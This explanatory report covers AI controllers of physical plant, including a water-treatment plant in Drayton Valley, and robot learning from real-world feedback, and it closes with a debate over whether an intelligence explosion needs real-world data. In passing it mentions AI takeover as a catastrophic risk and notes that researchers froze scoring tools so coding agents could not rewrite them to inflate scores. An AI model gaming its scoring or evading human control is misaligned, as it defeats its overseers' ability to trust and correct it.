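# When Advanced AI Gains Physical Control and Real-World Training Feedback

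## What would an AI system need in order to act on the physical world and learn from it?

Most AI systems in everyday use produce text, images or computer code, and a person decides what to do with the result. A smaller number send their output to an actuator, a device such as a motor, valve, switch or robot arm that turns a command into physical change. Automatic controllers such as household thermostats have existed for a long time, but the controller can now be a model that learned its behaviour from data, and the results of its actions can be used to train it further.

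Many accounts of catastrophic risk from AI assume that advanced systems will act on the physical world and learn from it on a large scale. To act, a system needs the right engineering and someone's consent. Training it on the outcomes is a separate decision, which other people often make.

The water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, a town of about 8,000 people in Alberta, Canada, is a useful small case because researchers have described it in unusual detail. *GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains that the plant adds chemicals to river water so that dissolved solids clump together, then pulls the water through a filter membrane. Several times a day, it reverses the process to clean the membrane (backwashing). Hemmadi (2025), in *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*, reported that software from RLCore, an Edmonton company, now adjusts both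 the chemical dose and the frequency of backwashing. This specialised controller needs far less data and power than the large language models behind chatbots, so it isn't evidence of what those models could do with physical equipment, but it does show what must be in place before any model can run such equipment.

### Four requirements for physical action

To run a pump, an AI system needs the skill to do it, a working connection to sensors and actuators, permission to issue commands, and enough reliability to keep that permission.

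A developer can demonstrate a controller's competence in simulation, without operating real equipment. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a suite of simulated control problems for testing learning algorithms, includes a town's water network in which a controller decides how much water the pumps draw from reservoirs and send out. At every time step the controller earns one score for the share of demand it meets and another for avoiding overflow, and it aims to maximize their sum over the whole run. A high total is evidence that the controller works well in the simulator, but real plants also depend on things that no sensor measures. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, RLCore's chief executive, Ganesh Rao, gives the example of a big football game. The operator expects the load on the system to rise that day, but the software has no data on when games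 are scheduled.

Connecting an AI system to physical equipment can be easy or very hard. RLCore's software runs on servers at the plant, on top of the existing control system, and needs no new hardware. Elsewhere the obstacles are larger, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical plant such as power stations, factories and water works. Much of it is old and lacks standard data formats, and an AI system may be too slow for the control process. The guidance also encourages operators to send data out of the plant's network to the AI system without giving that system persistent access back in. If the connection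 runs only one way, the AI system can receive the plant's readings but can't control its equipment.

People decide how much permission to give an AI system. At Drayton Valley, the operators set the ranges within which the software may make changes. In RLTune, the product RLCore took to a waterworks conference in June 2026, an operator can take manual control at any time. Rao's explanation was that "we don't think the world is ready for a completely autonomous AI algorithm".

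An AI system can be competent without being reliable. A pump controller that saves energy on 364 days of the year and floods a street on the last one might have an excellent average score, but it would still lose its permission to run the pumps. CISA and its partners warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industrial settings, and that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions there. They also warn that a model can grow less accurate as conditions in the plant diverge from its training data, and they want a failsafe that returns any AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control.

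Developers who want lasting permission to let an AI system control physical equipment tend to earn it gradually. In the early pilot at Drayton Valley, the plant sent all its water into the sewage system so that the experiments could not affect the town's supply, according to *ISL Adapt*, a project page of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) proposes a milder precaution, in which engineers gradually introduce the learned pump settings alongside the existing routine because the simulation behind them may contain errors.

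The gains so far look useful but modest. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations* reports that the pilot could cut chemical use by 13% and water wasted in backwashing by 15%. Rao cited a saving of 15% or 20% on another customer's power bill, but that figure came from a simulation, and he said he would be happy with 5%. These numbers come from organisations that promote the technology, and RLCore co-founder Martha White also co-authored the academic work on the plant.

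### How an outcome becomes training feedback

Training feedback is information about how well an action turned out, which a developer or an automatic procedure uses to change a model's parameters. RLCore uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that score well. This training produces a policy, which in robotics means the learned rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. For a pump, the policy takes in tank levels and pressures and outputs a speed.

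Before an outcome can change a policy, a person or machine has to record it and attribute it to a particular action. A verifier, meaning any person, program or instrument that judges whether an attempt succeeded, then has to score it, and whoever controls the data has to admit it to training. Any one of these four steps can fail while the others work.

Industrial sites are best at recording data. The Drayton Valley system reports 480 sensor values every second, which gives more than 31 million time-stamped observations a year. But the sensors get dirty and produce noise until an operator cleans them, and the log has gaps from when the plant was down for maintenance.

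Working out which action caused which result is much harder, because causes overlap and effects can be delayed. Janjua and colleagues note that a change in chemical dose alters the pressure on the filter within 30 minutes, while too much dosing can degrade the filter over months. During those months, the spring thaw may fill the river with silt, or a fire in the town may suddenly increase demand on the pumps. If the filter performs badly in June, the system can't tell from the log alone whether April's dosing was to blame.

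Real plants often lack the kind of formula a simulator uses to score actions. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022), which introduces a simulator and a dataset for a real water distribution system, notes that in real-world problems the learner usually has no indication of how efficient its actions are. Someone has to build the verifier, which means deciding how much a saved kilowatt-hour is worth against a slightly higher risk of a dry tank.

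Whether recorded data is used for training depends on who owns it, on policy, and on how the system is designed. CISA and its partners point out that operators may not want vendors to train AI on operational data, which can be sensitive or contain intellectual property, and that a contract can forbid it. One technical reason they give is that a pressure or flow reading that would otherwise be short-lived may persist in statistical form inside a model trained on it. RLTune starts from a year or two of a plant's historical data, which includes past operators' choices, but White told WaterWorld that the software does not learn directly from what an operator does after taking over by hand.

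Because each of these steps loses information, much depends on sample efficiency, meaning how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A system learning about spring thaws can practice on a thousand of them in a simulator, but on only one a year at the river in Drayton Valley.

### Acting without learning, and learning without acting

The same plant has supplied examples of each. When Janjua and colleagues described it in 2023, its backwashing followed a strict schedule and its daily maintenance test began at 4:30 in the morning. Such a scheduler moves real water but doesn't learn from the results. A more sophisticated controller can also stay fixed after deployment. The same paper lists projects in which engineers used reinforcement learning to train a controller in simulation, then deployed it without further training. These included controllers for navigating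 stratospheric balloons and shaping plasma in a fusion reactor.

In the opposite case, a model learns from a plant it cannot act on. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, used sensor logs from Drayton Valley's membrane-filtration pilot to build a stand-in for the plant. Engineers could use it to choose a learner's settings, such as how sharply it adjusts to each new reading, before running the learner on real equipment. The learner in the study only predicted future readings of pressure, temperature and cloudiness, and took no actions that affected the plant. The team tested its models on parts of the log it had held back.

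Two neural networks, each trained on the logs to predict the next reading from the last, tended to break down after roughly 50 to 100 steps of simulated operation as small errors compounded. A cruder method, which looks up similar moments in the log and continues from what followed them, produced realistic traces of membrane pressure over 30,000 steps, though it did less well on other sensors. It also generally ranked the candidate settings correctly. This is a proof of concept for prediction, but a simulator used for control would also have to represent what happens when the learner intervenes.

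Logs are also limited for that purpose because they contain only the actions that somebody took. Janjua and colleagues cite earlier work on heating and cooling systems whose developers avoided training on operators' records because the operators had tried too few of the possible actions. Janjua's team also found that a system can benefit from continued feedback without having any power to act. A predictor that kept updating as new readings came in was significantly more accurate than one that stopped learning after training on past data. One would expect this at a plant whose river changes with the season and whose sensors drift.

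### Three levels of authority

Permission to act comes at three broad levels: the system advises a person, it acts under a person's approval, or it acts alone.

AI systems commonly advise the people who control equipment. Hemmadi describes software from the Toronto company Basetwo that recommends temperatures and pressures to plant engineers, who then decide what to do. In 2025, the company was working on letting the software control the equipment directly. Daily Excelsior's *AI-based Water Pump Monitoring System launched by PHED Jammu* describes 418 panels in the Indian city of Jammu that use AI to monitor the condition of pumps and motors, while engineers switch the pumps on and off through a mobile app.

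Under approval, the system can carry out a change once somebody has agreed to it. In ETN's *Tekoäly ei saa vielä päättää teollisuusverkoissa*, a Finnish article on factory data networks, Timo Lindfors of the IT company Advania says staff want the AI to explain what it proposes, why, and with what risks. They then make the change themselves or have the AI make it. Lindfors knew of no Finnish industrial site where an AI system altered the network without human approval, but he expects the limits to loosen as the systems prove reliable.

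RLCore's controller adjusts doses without a person approving each change. White justifies this by arguing that people cannot sit at a terminal and alter a dosing rate every five minutes. People still set the controller's limits and can override it. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit this kind of unattended active control because of safety concerns and delays in the system's response.

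How much authority a system has also affects the quality of its feedback. If an engineer rejects a recommendation, nobody learns how it would have turned out, and if the engineer adjusts it first, the outcome partly reflects those adjustments. A system that acts alone gets clearer evidence about its own choices, but it also carries out the bad ones.

Deployment means using a system in real operations, as distinct from showing in a test that it can do a task. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and society. Amii's *From Research to Reality* counts three water and wastewater plants in Alberta and British Columbia that use RLCore's system, so the system has been deployed but has diffused very little.

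### Why the question belongs to catastrophic risk

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes AI takeover as the risk that sufficiently advanced AI might be misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. Many of the ways this could happen involve physical infrastructure, because a society that loses its water, power or factories has lost most of its means of resisting. Human attackers already target such systems. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, a threat-intelligence specialist points to cyberattacks on water systems across the American Midwest, which she links to Iran. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the US National Security Agency says organisations are increasingly building AI into operational technology, which opens new points of attack.

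Feedback also matters because it could speed up AI progress. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops through which AI could improve AI. Each loop would accelerate progress if doubling the effort put in more than doubled the output, because the next doubling would then arrive sooner than the last.

| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Main time lag | Authors' rough odds that the loop accelerates progress by itself |
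|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and refinements made after the main training run | About 3 months to train a new leading model; much less for later refinements | 50% |
| Chip technology | The quality of computer chips | Many months to fit new technology into factories and print a large stock of chips | 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips, with robots building and running the factories | Years to build new factories | 80% |

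Software research is the loop with the shortest lag, and it also depends least on the physical world. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate it first, partly because AI companies can generate the data they need and have direct access to their own workflows. People disagree about whether software progress could continue for long without new data from outside. Davidson and colleagues think chip research is harder to score automatically because its experiments require physical equipment. Chip production needs robots that mine, transport and build, which makes it part of the wider argument about industry that expands itself.

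The odds in the table leave out human bottlenecks such as regulation and conflict, so the authors say the overall likelihood of acceleration is lower. In terms of the water plant example, the odds assume that permission is available. This assumption is most realistic for software, where a company can largely authorise its own experiments, and least realistic for chip production, where the machines would need land, electricity and the consent of many owners and governments.

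## How do machines improve by acting in the physical world?

Much of the recent research on learning from physical outcomes uses robot arms because they can repeat a task often. An arm on a workbench can attempt the same job every few minutes, with someone putting the objects back between tries, whereas a learner at Drayton Valley gets one spring thaw a year.

The robots learn by repeating a loop. A person or machine resets the scene, for example by pulling a pin out of its hole and returning it to the tray. The robot runs its policy, and a verifier judges the attempt. A training program then uses the result to update the policy.

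The starting policy is often a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes images and instructions and outputs robot movements. Developers first train it to imitate people who operate the robot by remote control. Imitation works well until the robot makes a mistake that those people never made. If it grips a phone slightly crooked, it may end up in a position that no demonstration covered and get the later steps wrong too. When the robot practises, it encounters the situations its own mistakes create, so developers can train it on those as well.

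### Why physical practice is expensive

Physical attempts are slow compared with simulated ones. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project that ran thousands of simulated attempts per minute. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots together completed 24 physical attempts per minute. The robots were packing a phone and its accessories into a box, which takes two to three minutes. With the pauses between attempts, each robot finished about one box every four minutes.

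Robots also break down. During that run, which lasted just under eight hours, the team recorded 30 faults on 22 of the robots. Most began with a computer or network problem, and others with a battery, joint or sensor. A new fault, or a cluster of them, interrupted the fleet every 22 minutes on average. The fleet lost only 1.3% of its total robot time to faults, because the software could restart one robot's program while the others kept working. Uneven pauses and working speeds could have caused a much larger loss. When the team replayed its logs as if every robot had to wait for the slowest one before each update, it found that the fleet would have collected only a third as many attempts.

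The physical world is also noisy. Friction, contact and the exact position of an object vary between attempts, so a policy can look better after an update just by chance. If a robot succeeds in 95 of 120 trials (79%), its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 85% (the 95% confidence interval). At four minutes each, those trials would take one robot eight hours.

Training also requires a verifier, a system that checks whether each attempt succeeded. A program can check a chess move with very little computation, but checking whether a zip tie is fastened takes cameras, image-recognition software and a rule for interpreting the pictures. If the verifier counts some failures as successes, training will make those failures more common.

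### Coding agents that run the experiments

In most robot learning, people reset the scene, judge the robot's attempts and decide what to change in the training method. Xiao's team, from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley, tried to hand this work to coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs on their own.

At the beginning, people record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts, and coding agents write a program that tells the two apart. For inserting a pin, the program combines the camera's view of the pin, the height of the gripper and the force on it. For a zip tie, it uses two cameras, because from a single angle the strap can seem to pass through the head when it doesn't. The agents also write routines that reset the scene, and people assess how well all of these tools work. The gripper has a force limit, so a bad contact makes the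 arm stall instead of damaging something.

After that, the tools stay fixed, which also stops an agent from raising its score by rewriting the scoring program. The agents now work without human direction. An agent reads the logs and videos of past attempts, looks up published methods, edits the training code and tests the new policy on the robot. When there are several robots, each has its own agent, and the agents share code and results so they can copy what works.

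In one pin-insertion run, the agents tried more than 70 ideas, but a few ideas accounted for most of the progress. The biggest gain, 10.8 percentage points, came from discouraging large departures from demonstrated behaviour while the policy learned by trial and error. Later refinements added about one point each.

The main result is a 99% success rate on tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into a marked position (Push-T), putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie. But a trial counts as a success if the robot completes the task within eight retries. If the nine tries were independent, a policy that worked only 40% of the time would reach the same figure, since the chance of nine failures in a row is 0.6⁹, or about 1%. The real tries aren't independent, because the robot can see what went wrong and recover. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovery is part of what makes a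 robot useful. That seems right for a dropped pin, which the robot can pick up again, but the argument is less reassuring for jobs where the first mistake causes damage the robot can't undo.

Adding robots sped up learning, but far less than proportionally. On Push-T, going from one robot to eight cut the time to a perfect score from roughly five hours to two. Learning was 2.5 times as fast, so each added robot contributed, on average, about a fifth as much speed as the first. Total robot time rose from about 5 hours to 16. The time for pin insertion fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes, a speed-up of at least 2.25 times, or a little under a fifth of the first robot's speed per added robot.

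Part of the reason is that agents in a larger team spend more time reading each other's work while their robots stand idle. Token use (tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write) also grows faster than the number of robots. Tokens used per minute rose roughly in line with the number of agents up to four, then jumped at eight. The total number of tokens needed to reach a working policy grew much faster than the time fell. A laboratory in a hurry might accept that trade, but these figures give no reason to expect that a thousand robots would learn a task a thousand times faster.

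The same experiments showed a sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when something learned in simulation is used on real hardware. Xiao's team gave Push-T to three coding agents, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which wrote control rules as code instead of training a neural network. All three solved the task in simulation, but two failed on the real robots. A simulated block slides the same way every time, while a real block's motion depends on friction and on small differences between robots. For the later tasks, the team encouraged the agents to combine written rules with trained networks and to test ideas on several robots.

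Some of what the agents worked out carried over to a related task. After the pin experiments, they summarized what had helped, and the team gave the summary to agents that were starting to work on inserting a graphics card into a motherboard. With the summary, those agents also reached a high success rate.

### Learning from a fleet

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the experience of 16 two-armed robots made by AgiBot, the company where most of the team works. The robots shared one policy for eight tasks. Four involved restocking grocery shelves and coolers. The other four were longer, taking three to five minutes each: brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes. Training on the robots lasted four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of data. A person could take over to correct an attempt, and the correction went into the training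 data.

In long tasks it is hard to tell which movements mattered. A robot making tea receives a reward of 1 if the whole attempt succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, after thousands of small movements. Wang's team therefore trained a second network, the critic, to estimate from any point in an attempt how well it is likely to end. In simplified form, the critic's target for a movement is

*r + γV*

where *r* is the reward received during the movement, *V* is the predicted value of the situation that follows, and *γ*, which is at most 1, discounts later rewards. Because each estimate moves towards the one after it, a success at the end gradually raises the value of the steps that led there. The policy then shifts towards movements that the critic rates highly.

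The critic learns a spread of possible values for each situation, and training takes *V* from a chosen point in that spread. A single average could hide a difficult manoeuvre that rarely works but is worth repeating. When the team used a single estimate instead, the score on the four long tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78.

The policy averaged 0.95 across all eight tasks. Imitation alone had reached 0.76, and reinforcement learning on previously collected data had raised that to 0.88, so the four hours of new practice added the last 0.07. The paper calls the average a 95% success rate, but it combines complete successes on the grocery tasks with partial credit for each step of the long tasks. A robot that completes five steps of a long task and fails the sixth still scores 0.83, so the average of 0.91 on the long tasks does not mean that the robots completed 91% of their teas and cocktails.

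*Learning from Fleet Experience* used a larger fleet and removed the human corrections from the final stage of training. Its method, Collective Experience Learning, trains the policy to imitate the fleet's own successful attempts. It uses failed attempts to determine which parts of those successes the policy should practise most.

If a robot drops a charger while packing a box, for example, the software takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end of the failed attempt. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for moments when the scene and the robot's posture looked similar, and typically keeps the ten closest matches, along with a second of movement before and after each. The policy then trains more often on what the successful robots did in that situation, and never imitates the failed movements.

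The arithmetic behind "more often" is simple. Each short sequence of successful movements has a weight *w*, and after every search the software sets

*new w = 0.88 × old w + overlap*

where the overlap is 1 if the sequence lies wholly inside a matched segment, 0.5 if half of it does, and 0 if none does. The chance of training on a sequence is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If robots keep failing at the charger, the relevant sequences keep gaining weight. Once they stop, the extra weight halves after five or six further searches, and training moves on to other problems.

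The policy's success rate at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3% after training with 96 robots. The team tested the policy 120 times before training and 120 times after, and failures fell from 25 to 2, a drop far too large to be luck. The two robots used for these tests had supplied no training data, although they were the same model as the rest. People operating the robots by remote control succeeded only 75% of the time, probably because it is awkward to work through a robot's grippers.

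Selecting the right successes was essential in a test with 16 robots. The full method reached 86.7%, while training on randomly chosen successes left the policy at 64.2%, well below where it had started. The paper includes a proof that a small update towards random successes should help, and that one towards well-chosen successes should help more. The first part of that prediction failed on this task. The proof assumes a single tiny step on fresh successes from the current policy, whereas real training takes many steps on older data.

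Fleet size also mattered. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets collected more data. Going from 16 robots to 96 cut failures on phone packaging from 16 in 120 to 2 in 120. With eight robots, however, training made the policy worse at both packaging phones and screwing together a stool. The team suggests that a small fleet may not produce enough varied successes to match its failures. If so, a company with few robots could struggle to start this kind of learning.

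Both fleet studies also tested RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that learns from robot attempts, demonstrations and human corrections. It averaged 0.85 in the work by Wang and colleagues. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, it scored 75% on phone packaging, slightly below the starting policy. Each team built its own version of RECAP, and the second team ran only one round of training, so these results are weak evidence of how well Physical Intelligence's own system can perform.

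### Can simulated practice replace the real thing?

If physical practice is so costly, a developer might prefer to do most of it in simulation, but it is hard to know whether the simulation is good enough. *RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with one real demonstration per task, recorded on a two-armed robot.

A coding agent uses the first frame of the recording to build a three-dimensional copy of the scene. The final frame defines success, such as an apple resting in a bowl, and a person confirms the definition. The software then replays the robot's recorded commands in the copy. These commands worked in reality, so if the simulated gripper closes on empty air, the copy is wrong. A second check compares the outlines of the simulated objects with those in the video. Neither check can determine an object's weight or friction, so the software varies these at random during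 practice.

Once the copy passes, a coding agent writes a control program, runs it in simulation, finds the first step that failed and revises it. It keeps a revision only if the program succeeds more often on a separate set of object positions. On eight tabletop tasks, the finished programs succeeded in 97% of simulated trials with new arrangements of the objects, while the agent's first attempts had averaged 27%.

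On real hardware, the programs succeeded in 80% of 280 trials. The 97% success rate in simulation comes from the original robot alone, while the 80% covers four different robots, so the drop doesn't measure only the sim-to-real gap. Three of the four had no demonstration of their own and practised in the simulated copy made for the first. Reusing the copy is an advantage over physical practice, which wears out hardware and, as Sun and colleagues point out, needs specially built reset equipment.

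The same paper shows how easily simulated practice can go wrong. When the team made objects 10% too large or small, or placed the table 2 centimetres too low, programs that scored 100% in the correct simulation scored 0% on several tasks. Another program scored 100% after knocking a carton flat, because the definition of success was loosely worded. The checks caught most of the errors in size and position, but only because there was a real recording to compare with.

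Sergey Levine, a roboticist who co-authored Physical Intelligence's work on learning from experience, argues in his essay *Sporks of AGI* that substitute data can supplement real robot experience but can't replace it. Such data includes simulations, videos of people, and recordings made with hand-held grippers. According to readers who restate his argument, substitute data helps only where it overlaps with what the real robot will encounter. As models become more capable, they get better at telling simulation from reality, so what they learn in simulation applies less to the real robot. A developer could hide the differences from the model, but this would discard information that a capable model could have used.

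Some of Levine's readers disagreed. One pointed out that tennis players can become quite good through drills, which substitute for matches, so the useful question is how much real experience a robot needs. Another suggested that simulators might become realistic faster than models become good at detecting them.

RESET partly answers the first of those readers. One real demonstration and a lot of simulated practice can produce a program that usually works for short tabletop tasks, when objects are within a few centimetres of where they stood in the recording. That is evidence against any claim that robots need large amounts of real data for every skill. But Levine's argument is mainly about general-purpose models, and Sun's team had to rebuild and check a separate scene for each task. Doing that for every kitchen and warehouse a general-purpose robot might enter seems impractical.

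The fleet studies suggest that real practice helps most when robots can already do a task fairly well. The robots in these studies started at that level, and practice removed many of their remaining failures. Since the teams tested different tasks on different machines, we can't tell from their success rates whether a good simulation would have produced the same improvement more cheaply.

### How much of the improvement comes from people?

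All four projects reduced the amount of human work, but people still contributed at different points.

| Project | What people supplied beforehand | What people did during practice |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Labelled examples of success and failure; feedback on the reset and scoring tools | No part in choosing or judging experiments |
| Wang and colleagues | Demonstrations and guided exploration of likely failures | Took control when an attempt needed correcting |
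| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Demonstrations and corrections | Labelled every attempt as a success or failure, reset the scenes and watched for safety problems |
| Sun and colleagues | One demonstration per task; approval of the success criterion | No corrections, since practice took place in simulation |

The entry for Xiao's team describes the research loop, not the whole laboratory. The paper's acknowledgements thank five people for operating the fleet.

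In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, human demonstrations and corrections improved the policy more than the autonomous practice that followed. Averaged over five tasks, the policy succeeded 36.3% of the time after imitating demonstrations, 81.0% after human corrections, and 97.3% after learning from the fleet's own attempts. The last step removed 86% of the remaining failures without anyone showing the robots what to do. But a person had to judge each attempt, and the 96-robot run alone produced 9,834 of them.

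Better automatic verifiers, such as the scoring programs in ENPIRE, could remove much of that labour. *Learning from Fleet Experience* cites work by Ghasemipour and colleagues in which a model predicts how many steps remain in a task. The prediction can serve as both a reward and a success detector, which lets a fleet practise with limited supervision. Resets may be harder to automate, because they are physical tasks too. A robot that can't reliably pack a box may not be able to unpack it either, and someone still has to fix a broken joint.

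A robot can also adapt without training feedback in the sense used here. In *VLRLA*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a policy a memory of its recent movements and the rewards they earned. The policy's parameters stay fixed during use, but its movements change as the memory fills. On six simulated tasks absent from its training, the memory raised average success from 53.3% to 60.6%. The gain is modest, but the method avoids the tens of minutes to hours of data collection that Shi and colleagues say parameter updates usually require. The method also complicates any rule about who may train on a robot's data, because a customer could forbid all training and still have a machine that changes its behaviour with experience.

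### Reliability, new skills and better successors

The experiments provide good evidence that physical feedback can make robots more reliable at tasks people have chosen in advance, but much less evidence that it gives them broad new skills. *Learning from Fleet Experience* trained a separate policy for each task on a single type of robot. Wang's team trained one policy for eight tasks, which is more general, but tested it on those same eight. Learning to brew tea and pack shoes might not make a robot any better at changing a tyre. The closest result to a new skill came from the graphics-card task in ENPIRE, where written advice from one insertion problem helped with another.

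None of the projects produced a robot system that improved its own successor unaided. In ENPIRE, the coding agents improved policies that move robot arms. Those policies don't write training code, so improving them doesn't make the agents better at the next round of research. The parameters of the language models behind the agents did not change during the experiments. Sun's team likewise used existing models from OpenAI and Anthropic to build the simulations and write the programs.

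The loop would reinforce itself only if the robots' results improved the models that direct the research, or if the robots built more robots and the computers that train them. Packing phones and inserting pins are small parts of building robots and computers. The first route also depends on whether general AI progress needs feedback from the physical world.

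## Can AI improve rapidly without feedback from the real world?

AI systems already help develop their successors, although people still direct the work. Many researchers expect AI to take over all of AI research. They disagree about what would follow, because a system that is very good at AI research may not be able to run a farm or repair a boiler.

On one view, once AI can do AI research, it will soon be able to do nearly everything else. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicts in *Automating AI Research* that AI will come to carry out AI research from end to end. The result could be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace while hardware stays roughly fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that such progress could be especially rapid because it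 wouldn't have to wait for factories. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Forethought's Tom Davidson suggests that fewer than a hundred top researchers may drive today's biggest innovations, whereas a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI researcher. Those copies might invent a learning method so efficient that AI could learn most other work from a little real-world experience.

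Another view is that broad skill needs slow practice in the real economy. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) accepts that AI may automate AI research and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field) is possible, but he denies that automating AI research leads quickly to superintelligence.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, also thinks experience is essential, but he expects it to speed up progress. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" in which copies of one model do different jobs, learn as they work and combine what they learn. The copies might share everything they learn, whereas an experienced plumber can pass only part of their skill to an apprentice.

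The answer affects how much warning people would get. If AI can improve rapidly inside a data centre, a company could develop a dangerous system while outsiders noticed little. If AI has to learn through deployment, thousands of firms would see it improving. Reed concludes that AI policy may be paying too much attention to what companies do internally.

### Reed's argument

Reed starts from the claim that AI systems get good at what they practise. Companies now train language models partly in reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, which describes one engineer spending a week on each environment to fix one observed failure in a leading model. If better AI research produced general skill as a by-product, it would be odd for companies to fix failures one at a time.

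Reed's next premise is that the data for practising most tasks doesn't exist. The internet holds a lot of writing about work but few records of people doing it. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed compares training on text for most other jobs to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A boiler manual, for example, lists the steps of a repair but doesn't record what the plumber's hands felt. He argues that better sample efficiency can't fix this, because even a learner that needs a thousandth of the data still needs some.

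AI researchers could try to simulate the missing practice, but they would have to know whether the simulated practice was working. Here Reed relies on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less trustworthy once people optimise for it. Suppose a company tests a hundred versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Some versions score well because they are better at the task, and others because they happen to exploit a flaw in the test. The more versions the company tries, the more the winner's score is likely to overstate its skill.

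Reed's example is SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether models can fix problems in real open-source software. He reports that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading. A company that looked only at the scores would overestimate its progress. An AI researcher inside a data centre would have the same difficulty judging whether a new training method had made its successor better at running a restaurant. Reed uses the term "Goodhart singularity" for a runaway improvement in test scores without a matching improvement in skill outside the laboratory.

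This example weakens the data-centre view less than it may seem to. An AI company can ask its own engineers whether they would accept a piece of code, and it soon finds out if bad code breaks its systems. Reed concedes in a footnote that companies such as Anthropic benefit from being their own customers for coding. Goodhart's law also applies to deployment, since profits and votes are measures too. For example, an AI system that sold unsuitable insurance might seem to perform very well until customers made claims.

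The last premise, about markets, is that some information comes into existence only when people act, an idea Reed associates with the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises. Nobody knows how many customers will buy a new product until a company offers it and competitors respond. A simulator can't contain preferences that nobody has yet revealed. Reed compares this to the time he prepared alone for a twelve-hour board game and found his plan useless within minutes of the start.

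That seems right for launching a company or running for office, but it matters less for much physical work. Whether a pipe leaks doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. A robot plumber's difficulty would be the gap between simulation and the real world. People also enter new markets without this information, and some learn fast. So Reed's premise shows that some learning has to wait for deployment, but it doesn't establish how long that learning would take.

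### Davidson's reply

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson responds to arguments of this kind. He distinguishes three ways an AI company can be short of data. It may need more of the kind it already has (quantity), examples of the same skills performed better (quality), or examples of skills that its data leaves out, such as operating machines in a factory (coverage). Reed's claim that most of the relevant data doesn't exist is mainly about coverage.

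Davidson then considers how much these shortages would matter in three phases of progress.

| Phase | What happens | Main data problem | Davidson's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Companies improve models as they do now, until AI matches people at AI research | Few examples of skills such as judging which experiments are promising | Possibly a significant delay |
| Software intelligence explosion | AI improves AI software inside a data centre | Human data stops at human quality and doesn't cover newly invented techniques | Slower progress, though he'd be surprised if it took more than twice as long |
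| Broad deployment | AI learns thousands of specific jobs | Few examples of most real jobs | In competitive industries, AI learns to do most work within about a year |

Davidson makes a large concession in the first row. He thinks that what models learn through reinforcement learning still has fairly limited carryover to other tasks. If that doesn't change, companies may have to build practice tasks for most parts of AI research before AI can take it over. Reed similarly argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that AI research includes running enormous computing clusters and coordinating dozens of projects, which people learn to do by experience. Their views on this phase are fairly close, but they disagree about what happens once AI has matched human researchers.

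Davidson marks that point by a comparison. AI reaches parity when a company would make about as much research progress using only its AI systems as it would using only its human researchers. Because the two have different strengths, he guesses that together they might supply ten times as much research labour as people alone. If labour accounts for half of software progress and computing power for the other half, the pace rises by a factor of

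*10^0.5 ≈ 3.2*

He rounds this to three, and estimates that AI progress as a whole would speed up by a factor of about two. These rough guesses imply that the explosion would begin as a moderate acceleration.

Davidson doesn't expect the quantity of data to hold back AI progress. Software progress means getting the same capability from less computing and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in each experiment. But Reed points to analysts who attribute most past progress to better data, not better algorithms, and Davidson says it's quite plausible that better data explains a large fraction. Extending the past trend therefore means assuming that data will keep getting better, even after AI has overtaken the people who now supply the best data.

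He expects this to become harder. Today companies can improve their data by filtering out poor text or paying experts for good examples. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build example financial models. To improve beyond the best experts, AI would have to produce better examples than any it had seen, perhaps by thinking about each one for much longer. That can work where checking an answer is easier than finding it, as in mathematics, but it uses scarce computing power.

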